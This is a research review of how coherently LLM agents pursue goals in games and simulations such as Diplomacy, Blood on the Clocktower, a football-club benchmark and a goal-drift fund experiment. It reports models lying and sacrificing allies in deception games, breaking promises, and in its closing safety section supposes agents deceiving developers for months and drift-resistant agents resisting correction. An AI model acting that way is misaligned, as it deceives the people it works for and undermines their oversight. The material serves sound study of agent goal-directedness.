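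An agent's share is the number of intentions it carried out divided by the number it neither sensibly revised nor botched. Suppose the older model writes down 100 intentions, sensibly revises 20, botches another 20 and carries out 45. Its share is 45/60, or 75 per cent. If the newer model also writes down 100 and revises 20, but botches none and carries out 60, its share is 60/80, also 75 per cent. The newer model will probably win more games, but only because it makes fewer mistakes.

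### Diplomacy scores from 2025

Duffy and colleagues provide a baseline from mid-2025, with their score for France's survival, supply centres and early wins.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
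| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

France scores 28 if it survives to 1925 with only its three starting centres, so Gemma-3-12B barely expanded. o3's average equals the score for surviving to 1925 with about 16 centres.

The top six models are too close to rank. The margins of error appear to be 95 per cent intervals, because they imply about the same uncertainty as the probability that Duffy and colleagues report for the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2. If so, about one time in eight, two equally good models would differ by chance as much as o3 and Llama-3.3-70B do.

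Reasoning training made no visible difference among these six models. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini averaged 40.2, while Kimi-K2 and Llama-4-Maverick, which lack this training, averaged 39.8. However, o3 clearly beat Kimi-K2 in games without messages, which suggests that it has better tactics.

The score is also a weak indicator of whether a model keeps its promises. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 scored within about a point of each other, but Kimi-K2 broke its promises far more often. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it broke promises.

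For later models, CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 60 per cent, o3 at 58 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57. The page does not explain how the games worked or how many each model played, so these figures are not evidence of progress.

### Games of lies and votes

Other games provide better evidence about recent models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which an evil team hides among the good players. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day, all the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the leader of the evil team, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins if the players execute the Demon.

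Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The points are on the Elo scale used in chess, which converts a lead of D points into an expected share of wins:

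P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 430, Astra should win about 92 per cent of its games against Opus 4.6. Patel concludes that models became much better within months at long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning.

The plays he describes support this better than the ratings do. In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns which players might be evil. One of the Demon's teammates privately suggested that the Demon accuse him, since his power worked even if he was dead. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player then used a special power to confirm that he had been evil. After that, the good players trusted the Demon, who kept killing them until the evil team won. A myopic team would have protected the teammate, but this team sacrificed him to gain trust that helped it days later, and it kept its story consistent throughout.

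In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team, which included a player who would secretly become the new Demon if the old one died. When the good players cornered the Demon, she joined the calls to execute him and proposed that, if the game continued afterwards, the village should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint loses the game for the good team immediately. The Saint accepted the deal, and the Demon used his last words to reinforce it, so the evil team used his execution to set up another way to win.

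Patel chose these games because they were striking, so they show what current models can do but not how often they do it. He says they also expose limits in the models' long-range strategy and reasoning. The ratings can't show how much coherence has improved, because a model that is only better at spotting lies will also win more often on the good team.

A second ranking, Clocktower Radio, reports results separately for the good and evil sides. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro led it with ratings of 1747 and 1743. Kimi had won 76 per cent of its games as good and 74 per cent as evil, while MiMo had won 88 and 58 per cent. Models with similar ratings can therefore differ in how well they detect lies and how well they tell them. However, the two models had played only 34 and 26 matches, so chance could explain the difference between their results.

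*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) ranked 49 models over 999 games based on the television contest *Survivor*. Seven players talk privately in pairs, make speeches and vote someone out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain. A player who survives by betraying others may lose those players' votes at the end, so some myopic moves reduce the chance of winning.

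Murphy estimated a skill λ for each model such that its chance of winning is its share of the total skill at the table:

P(i wins) = λ_i / Σ λ_j

The skill scores were 5.64 for GPT-5.5, 3.10 for GPT-5.2, 1.50 for o3 and 0.15 for o4-mini. Against six players with a score of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 48 per cent of games and o4-mini 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent, compared with the roughly 14 per cent expected by chance.

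OpenAI's newer models clearly win more in this game, but some of their lead may come from jury bias. OpenAI models were 15.7 percentage points more likely than other models to vote for an OpenAI finalist. Murphy accepts that such preferences cast doubt on the scoring method. Researchers could measure coherence directly from his published game logs, which contain the private conversations, the votes and the reasons for them. They could count how often a player voted against someone it had promised to protect, and check whether it had planned to.

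### Twenty years at a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a longer test, in which 15 models each ran a football club for 20 simulated years. The model trades players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and picks the team, over roughly 340 to 400 decision points. Each decision point starts a new conversation, in which the model receives a summary of the club's situation and a notebook it wrote earlier. Its plans carry over only if it writes them in the notebook.

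For a club that completes the 20 years with all its totals positive, the score is:

Score = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

H is honours points, with 100 for a league title and 20 for a place in the top four. V is the club's gain in net worth and M is the value of its squad, both in millions, adjusted for inflation and averaged over the last three seasons. The logarithms make each further gain worth less, so the first 1,000 honours points add 52 to the score and the next 1,000 add 12.

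Each model played three solo games against clubs run by simple programs, then one game in a league with all the other models. The last column shows the club's average end-of-season cash in the solo games, as a percentage of its net worth.

| Model | Solo score | Score in shared league | Idle cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 76.3 | 80% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.2 | 51.4 | 135% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 15.8 | 46% |
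| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 | 28.4 | 134% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 0.8 | 196% |

All 15 models reached the end of every solo game, and 14 of them averaged at least 68 points. A careful hand-written program averaged 17, and the best of six people playing for the first time scored 75. Current models, including some cheap open-weight ones, can therefore keep an organisation going for hundreds of decisions. Kimi K2.6 came second in the solo games with 88.5.

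Neither size nor price predicted a model's rank, and newer models did not always score higher. Fable 5 clearly beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, but Gemini 3.5 Flash (74.6) scored no higher than the older Gemini 3 Flash.

In one of the solo worlds, early success was a poor guide to success over 20 years. The models' order after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with their final order, and DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth.

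Of the behaviors Wang and colleagues examined, cutting slow investments near the end was most strongly linked to high scores. Fable 5 cut its investments in facilities and youth from 2.4 per season to 0.8 in the last four years, while Gemini 3.5 Flash increased its own from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. By then a new facility has little time to repay its cost, so building one does not help the final score. Higher-scoring models also kept less idle cash and renewed contracts earlier. Fable 5 typically opened talks 18 months before a contract expired, compared with 10 months for Opus 4.8.

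These habits resemble coherence because the models give something up now for a later result, or stop doing so when no later result is possible. GPT-5.2 similarly changed its play near a deadline in Payne's nuclear crises. The correlations with the final score were −0.58 for late investment, −0.50 for idle cash and 0.45 for early renewals. But with 15 models, chance alone would produce correlations at least this strong about 2, 6 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively, and Wang and colleagues examined at least six measures, which makes a chance finding more likely. Part of the link between idle cash and the final score also comes from the scoring rule, which counts money beyond three times the annual wage bill at 30 per cent of its value and players at 80 per cent, so hoarding cash directly lowers the score.

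### Notebooks and unused plans

The closest measure of whether a plan lasts comes from the models' notebooks. Wang and colleagues compared the wording of each model's notebook at the end of consecutive seasons, giving more weight to distinctive words. A similarity of 1 means the wording did not change, and 0 means the model rewrote everything.

Wang and colleagues describe two opposite failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similarity of 0.91 because it kept adding notes, which made the current situation hard to find among the old ones. The researchers say Claude Sonnet 5 (0.20) and Qwen3.7-Max (0.23) rewrote so much that no plan lasted long enough to carry out. Fable 5, at 0.39, kept the outline of its strategy and updated the details.

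However, the measure does not reliably predict success. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth in the solo games despite its overgrown notebook, and Haiku 4.5 came last with a similarity of 0.31, about the same as the typical model's. Similar wording is also a poor sign of a stable plan, because a model can reword the same plan every season or copy out a plan for 20 years without following it.

Opus 4.8's play in the shared league is one of the best examples of a recent model stating a plan and not acting on it. In year 10, it wrote that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19, it wrote that the scoring discounted its reserves and that it should turn them into young players. It still finished with about 2,100 million in idle reserves. Its notes were correct, and the harness showed it the notebook at each decision, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

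Opus 4.8 may still have lacked the skill to spend the money well. Sellers in the game have hidden minimum prices, which rise after each rejected bid. In the solo games, the typical model needed 30 offers per signing, while a program that could see the hidden prices needed one. But Opus 4.8 could also have invested in facilities in year 10, with a decade left for them to pay off. If it made few bids after writing each note, it was probably not trying to carry out its plan, whereas many rejected bids would mean that it tried and failed.

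Fable 5, by contrast, kept one plan for 20 years in the same league and revised it without starting again. Gemini 3 Flash took about twice as many actions (2,642 compared with 1,315) and led the table after five years. It then rewrote its notebook around each new crisis, and its board fired it twice. This difference fits the idea that coherence helps, but it comes from a single game. Wang and colleagues propose testing whether the notes cause the results by removing the notebook or inserting a plan into it, but they leave both experiments to future work.

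### Plans that are visible on the board

An agent can also pursue a long plan without notes if it can tell from the current position what to do next. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 reasoning models play 54 matches of a two-player war game. Each player tries to destroy the enemy base and sees only the map near its own units and buildings. A nuclear launch destroys the base at once, but the player first needs a working silo, a stock of uranium and the base's location.

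The models had no private notes. On each turn, they received the visible part of the board, the results of their last turn and the record of messages. Even so, 46 matches ended with a nuclear launch, all between turns 16 and 23. The winners had spent many turns assembling everything a launch needs, working out the next step afresh each time.

That is an achievement, though the nuclear route was in the prompt, and a finished silo and a growing stock of uranium make the next step obvious. A Diplomacy agent gets less help. If it is playing France and plans to turn on Italy in two game years, it has to keep track of that plan without any cue from the board.

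Models still have trouble keeping track of the position. The game engine rejected 295 of their 5,258 actions, about 58 per cent of them because of mistakes about the state of the board, such as giving an order to a unit that no longer existed. But such mistakes were not closely related to winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest rejected actions (1.1 per cent) but won only two of five matches, while GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches with 5.6 per cent of its actions rejected. Ricci calls the ranking preliminary because models played between 3 and 15 matches against different opponents.

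Some behavior that looked irrational in this game was sensible. The models accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires. A ceasefire stops conventional attacks but not nuclear ones, so accepting one could give the other side three undisturbed turns to finish its bomb.

### Threats that nobody checks for

An agent also needs to notice when a plan has stopped working. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an agent that failed to do this in the strategy game Civilization VI. It is one author's account of a personal project, not a controlled study. The agent had 76 tools for inspecting the game and acting in it.

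In one game, the agent dominated trade and was close to a diplomatic victory, but France's culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about 100 turns. The agent noticed too late to stop it peacefully. It destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices on turn 305 and still lost to France. In another game, the agent played India and built up its science while France spread its religion for 76 turns. The agent had tools to track religion and standing instructions to use them.

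The author blames the way the agent perceives the game. A person sees movement on a map and warnings on the screen, while the agent receives only the information it requests. The summary of the whole game it receives is four lines long and omits other players' religions. On this account, the harness caused the failure, and the agent's goal may have been intact. But the agent had access to instructions to check, so it also failed to remember an intention at the right moment, much like the agents in *PM-Bench*.

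Adding one line about religion to the summary would help to separate these causes. If the agent then responded to the threat, it was probably trying to win all along and had only failed to look for it. *FM-Bench*, whose harness sends the main facts automatically, offers some support for this explanation. A language model checked the notebooks from the first seven years of the shared league and found no club manager that had invented players or lost track of its league position. Kimi K2, by contrast, often misread the board in So Long Sucker. But the games and the models both differ, so better summaries may not be the reason for the difference.

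### The same model with and without reasoning

These comparisons are between different models, which also differ in size, age and training. Comparing one model with its reasoning switched on and off would test more directly whether reasoning makes agents coherent. Wang and colleagues ran all their models with reasoning on, as did Ricci, so neither study provides that comparison.

*Agent Island* includes a nearly matched pair of models, Kimi K2 and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking. The reasoning version had a skill of 1.13, and Kimi K2 had 0.24. But Kimi K2 played only 16 games and won none. Even with the reasoning version's win rate (22 of 166 games), it would have lost all 16 about 10 per cent of the time. The reasoning version also had further training, so reasoning during play may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning training did not guarantee success either, since a reasoning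 version of Qwen3 tied for last place with no wins in 32 games.

The amount of reasoning does not explain which models win either. In *FM-Bench*, the models averaged between 24 and 194 million tokens per solo game, and token use was almost unrelated to score. In *Age of LLM*, Kimi 2.6 used the most tokens per turn and lost all five of its matches. These comparisons are weak evidence about how more reasoning affects a given model, because a weak model may write more when it is struggling.

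Some of the smaller experiments varied reasoning within one model, with mixed results. A larger reasoning budget helped GPT-5.2 settle sooner in Liang and Xu's supply deals, but Llama-3.3-70B cooperated better without written reasoning in Liu and colleagues' repeated games. More reasoning may help an agent calculate what its plan requires, but it may also lead it to reason more about past betrayals.

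*FromPitch2Board* (2026) introduces a football simulation that varies the model, the harness (the software around the model) and the length of the game within one environment. Researchers could use it to check whether an apparent gain in coherence comes from the model or the harness.

None of the rankings above measures how often a model carries out its own stated intentions, so they can't show whether newer models do so more often. Researchers could measure this with the Duffy harness, since its agents record their intentions before they write orders. To test the effect of reasoning, they should give the model the same notes with reasoning on and off. Otherwise, the version without reasoning might write vaguer intentions, which are easier to fulfil. Researchers could let one version play and write the summaries, then replay only the order-writing step with both versions.

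Such a test would be fairly small. Researchers would need about 250 usable intentions for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 75 to 85 per cent in the share carried out. A single game of 50 movement turns could supply that many, but intentions from the same game depend on one another, so the sample should come from many games. It should also include turns on which a rival has just sent a tempting offer, because a model can easily keep to a plan when it has no attractive alternative.

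## What incoherent play shows about goal-directedness

Incoherent play seems to show that an agent is not robustly goal-directed, meaning that it does not reliably use its abilities to reach its goal. The inference has three premises:

1. The agent's goal is to win.
2. It had the ability to play in a way that served this goal better.
3. It repeatedly failed to do so.

A record of bad moves supports only the third premise. The second is false if the agent can't write a support order or can't work out which centres it can reach. The first is false if the agent is pursuing a goal other than the one in the game's prompt. Its developer probably trained it to be helpful, and the prompt may have given it a role to play. An agent playing France that gives up Belgium because England asked for it may be consistently pursuing helpfulness.

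Even if all three premises are true, the agent may still have a weak goal of winning, which it stops pursuing when it receives a friendly message or has to do a tedious calculation.

### Comparing results with abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a measure that takes ability into account. They compare an agent's results with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

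GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the agent's average result, and R_random is the average result of choosing actions at random. R_able is the best average result an agent with the same abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. An agent with poor abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

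The tasks involve up to five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, so it needs several for a good estimate. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 cm high on average. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm but builds towers averaging 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

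Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately to find out what a model could achieve. They ask the model for the height of a single block and record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights of all the blocks and picks the two that seem tallest. The other tasks work in a similar way.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
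| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
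| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway.

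The measure also separates models with similar results. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all the tasks used blocks, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but could not evaluate them, because these models often hallucinated the results of their own actions.

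The method assumes that a model tries hard in the separate tests. If the model measures carelessly there too, R_able will be too low and its score too high. The score also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with taking ten measurements of every block.

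### A version for Diplomacy

This method would be simplest to apply to the *SPIN-Bench* game in which France faces six powers that never move. Researchers could test separately whether a model finds routes to empty centres, works out how much support an attack needs, writes valid orders and follows a plan from its notes. A program with the same error rates as the model would then play France, always choosing the orders that seem to lead to the most centres. The centre counts below are invented.

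| Model | Random orders | Full use of its abilities | Actual result | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 10 | 0.5 |

Model A is more goal-directed than model B, although model B wins more centres. In the real experiment, o1-mini had 8 centres. It would resemble model A if it was bad at finding routes, or model B if it could find routes when asked but did not use them.

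R_able is much harder to estimate when opponents are active, because it depends on how six other players would react. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier arguments that tests based on behavior alone work poorly when several agents interact. Replaying single turns against fixed opponents would reduce the problem but would ignore longer plans.

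Researchers would also have to decide whether R_able includes lying. If it does, the Claude models that Every described as choosing defeat over betrayal would get low scores. Those scores would fairly describe how the models pursued victory, but would not necessarily indicate a fault. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for partial goal-directedness, such as making money but not by fraud. Calculating one score with deceptive strategies and another without them would show how much of a low score comes from honesty.

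### Signs that the agent knew better

An agent's reasoning can make inability a less likely explanation for its incoherence. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes coding agents that notice a conflict, state it in writing and then act without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out how the variables in a data set depend on one another, given that one of them, U, depends on none of the others. Its algorithm produced two links that broke this rule. The agent wrote that they contradicted the rule, then just reversed them. Claude Opus 4.8's unspent cash in *FM-Bench* is a similar case.

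However, noticing a problem takes less skill than solving it, and the coding agent may not have known what else to do. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful behavior by agents, interprets agents' reasoning more cautiously. If an agent acts badly even though its reasoning shows that it fully understood the situation, the researchers take this as a sign that its values failed. If the reasoning shows only partial understanding, they suspect that the agent lacked ability or that the reasoning does not reflect how it really decided.

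Arghal and colleagues looked inside a model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. It could clearly ignore the key, since it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs. The key distracted it merely by looking like part of the task, as an undefended centre far from the planned attack might distract a Diplomacy agent.

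The researchers also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. The model's internal activity contained more information about later moves before it reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. Researchers could similarly use a probe to check whether a model playing France still represents its plan to attack Munich when it orders the army back to Paris. But a model may represent a plan without using it, so they would also have to alter the representation and see whether the orders change.

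### Goal drift

An agent may also gradually move away from the goal it started with, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), measured this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets the agent's goal, which is either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The stocks are either profitable and polluting or clean and less profitable, so the agent can't serve both goals.

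In one setting, the agent receives news articles and emails that favor the other goal but contain no order to switch. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the agent invests according to its goal. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a real fund manager would also listen to investors.

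Emails that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance towards a pension fund, worked better than blunt demands. An agent that complies with them has drifted from the goal in its prompt, but possibly towards a goal from its training.

In a harder setting, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily before returning to reducing emissions. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, or up to about 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Longer phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs. But with the longest phase and added pressure, it failed to sell most of the polluting stocks it already owned.

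Arike and colleagues conclude that drift came mostly from the agents imitating their own earlier actions rather than from the length of the text, although they call part of the evidence only suggestive. Drift was much lower when they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated one token. It also stopped rising with the length of the phase when they cleared the agent's history but left its stocks in place. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports a similar result for a simulated vending-machine business. Every model failed in some runs, but the failures had no clear connection with how full the model's memory was.

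In Diplomacy, this kind of drift could make an agent too loyal. If an agent playing France has supported Germany for eight years and now needs Munich to win, its record contains dozens of friendly orders to imitate. It may keep its promises long after they have stopped helping it, and counting broken promises would not detect this failure.

### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure to abandon profits for lower emissions. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

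This is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because Menon and colleagues used an even more explicit prompt than the one that had nearly eliminated drift in the older models, and they left out some of the distractions. In the goal-switching test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably after a 32-step temporary phase, although the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done very well in the original test. The two tests are not directly comparable, because profit was the temporary goal in the original and the lasting goal in the new version.

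The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its goal. Another model then received the full record and ran the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently. In the longer goal-switching version of this test, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the right goal within ten steps.

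Many of the others knew the goal and invested new money for profit, but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-5-mini drifted too, so at least some of the drift was a misunderstanding.

Obedience to the system prompt didn't predict resistance to drift either. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it, yet was among the models most prone to inherited drift. In a second environment, where the agent prioritized patients in an emergency room, most models recovered fully from an inherited record. Drift therefore depends heavily on the task, and an agent that keeps to its goal in a trading simulation may not do so in Diplomacy.

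### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no goal consistently. They run a model on the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. An example with three sellers, for whom the best opening price is 80, illustrates this measure.

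| Seller's opening prices | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 76 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 76 or 84, equally often | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 74 or 82, equally often | 4 | 16 | 0.8 |

The seller that always asks for 76 makes the same mistake every time, as an agent with a wrong goal would. The seller that asks for either 76 or 84 is also wrong every time, but its errors cancel out on average.

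Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

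Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every case except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several attempts divided the variance by the number of attempts. With four attempts, the seller that asks for 74 or 82 would have a variance of 4 instead of 16, and its error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical for agents, because many actions can't be undone. Diplomacy is a partial exception. An agent could draft its orders many times in secret and submit the most common set, but it can't take back messages it has sent.

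### Objections to this measure

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence doesn't match what people normally mean by the word. Under that measure, a model that almost never fails can have high error-incoherence if its few mistakes are random, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has none. He also argues that a consistent error may reflect a lack of ability instead of a wrong goal. In his view, the results on model size tend to count against the claim that larger models are more incoherent.

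Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the effect of longer tasks is very robust, although the effect of size is complicated. In another reply, the team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between attempts at the same question. A long argument may make more of the answers look plausible than a short one. If so, answers would vary more with longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model was answering them.

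The main difficulty with applying error-incoherence to Diplomacy is that it compares separate attempts, while strategic coherence concerns the turns within one game. Suppose an agent playing France attacks Germany in half of its games and Italy in the other half, and carries through each attack for ten turns. Its choice of target varies, but it is coherent in every game. If it instead abandons every attack after two turns, it makes the same mistake in every game, so its error-incoherence is low even though its play is incoherent. Some variation is also good strategy. An agent that can defend only one of two centres should sometimes defend one and sometimes the other, or its rivals will know where to attack.

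### How much one broken promise shows

These problems make it hard to say how strongly a particular failure counts against goal-directedness. One way to reason about this is with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

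| Observation | If the agent has a firm goal and plays well | If it has no lasting goal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken promise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A costly breach that it did not plan | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 |

Someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should raise the probability that the agent has no lasting goal to 55 per cent after a broken promise (0.6/1.1), and to 89 per cent if the breach was unplanned and hurt the agent's own position (0.4/0.45). An agent that plays to win may plan to break promises, but it has no reason to break one without a plan and lose three centres as a result.

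More broken promises are not necessarily stronger evidence, because kept promises also count. A kept promise has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the agent breaks six promises out of ten, the combined ratio is 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.2, the same as for a single broken promise. This calculation also assumes that the promises are independent, which they often aren't, since one misreading of the board can lead France to break several at once.

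The ratio of 8 also depends on leaving out a third possibility, that the agent has a firm goal but plays badly. If such an agent would commit a costly, unplanned breach with a probability of 0.35, and all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the probabilities after the breach are 50 per cent for no lasting goal, 44 per cent for a firm goal with poor play and 6 per cent for a firm goal with good play. The breach makes a capable agent with a firm goal unlikely, but it barely distinguishes the other two hypotheses. Only a breach that the agent was clearly able to avoid would distinguish them, and the separate tests of Everitt and colleagues are a way to identify such a breach.

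### What follows for safety

Some of the harms that worry safety researchers require an agent to hold a goal for a long time. An agent deceiving its developers for months, for example, would have to keep its lies consistent. Menon and colleagues write that agents' inability to pursue goals steadfastly over long contexts currently limits the risk of deception and manipulation. They add that drift-resistant agents may also resist correction.

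Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. But if developers accidentally reward the wrong thing in training, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, so Hägele and colleagues consider research on this problem relatively more important.

Incoherence gives only limited protection against harmful plans. Such a plan may need only a few steps, and Gemini's betrayals in So Long Sucker needed two. Incoherence in a game also concerns a goal that the model has just read in a prompt. A goal from training could be much more stable, as the success of appeals to helpfulness in the fund experiment suggests. An agent might forget about Munich when a rival writes to it kindly, but still consistently try to please people.

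Developers may also remove the incoherence. RobertM points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the companies are trying to reduce errors overall, not to change the share that is random. A lower error rate would still make an agent better at long plans, including harmful ones, whatever share of the remaining errors is random. Changes to prompts and memory have already improved play in Diplomacy without further training.

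Incoherence can also be dangerous in itself. The LessWrong post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that careless agents in widespread use are a more pressing problem than scheming ones. Its author divides careless agents' failures into losing track of important information, not looking for it, and acting badly despite having it. To separate these, the author proposes repeating the information just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for more. Any failures that remained would point to the agent's values. The author expects few to remain but reports no experiment.

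Diplomacy could help measure how much protection incoherence provides. Researchers could give an agent playing France a secret second goal, such as keeping Turkey alive. They could then count how many turns the agent keeps defending Turkey when doing so loses it supply centres, first with the ordinary harness and then with one that adds better notes and a planning program. If the agent gives up after five turns with the ordinary harness but continues for forty with the improved one, the protection came mostly from the ordinary harness's limitations and would disappear with an upgrade.
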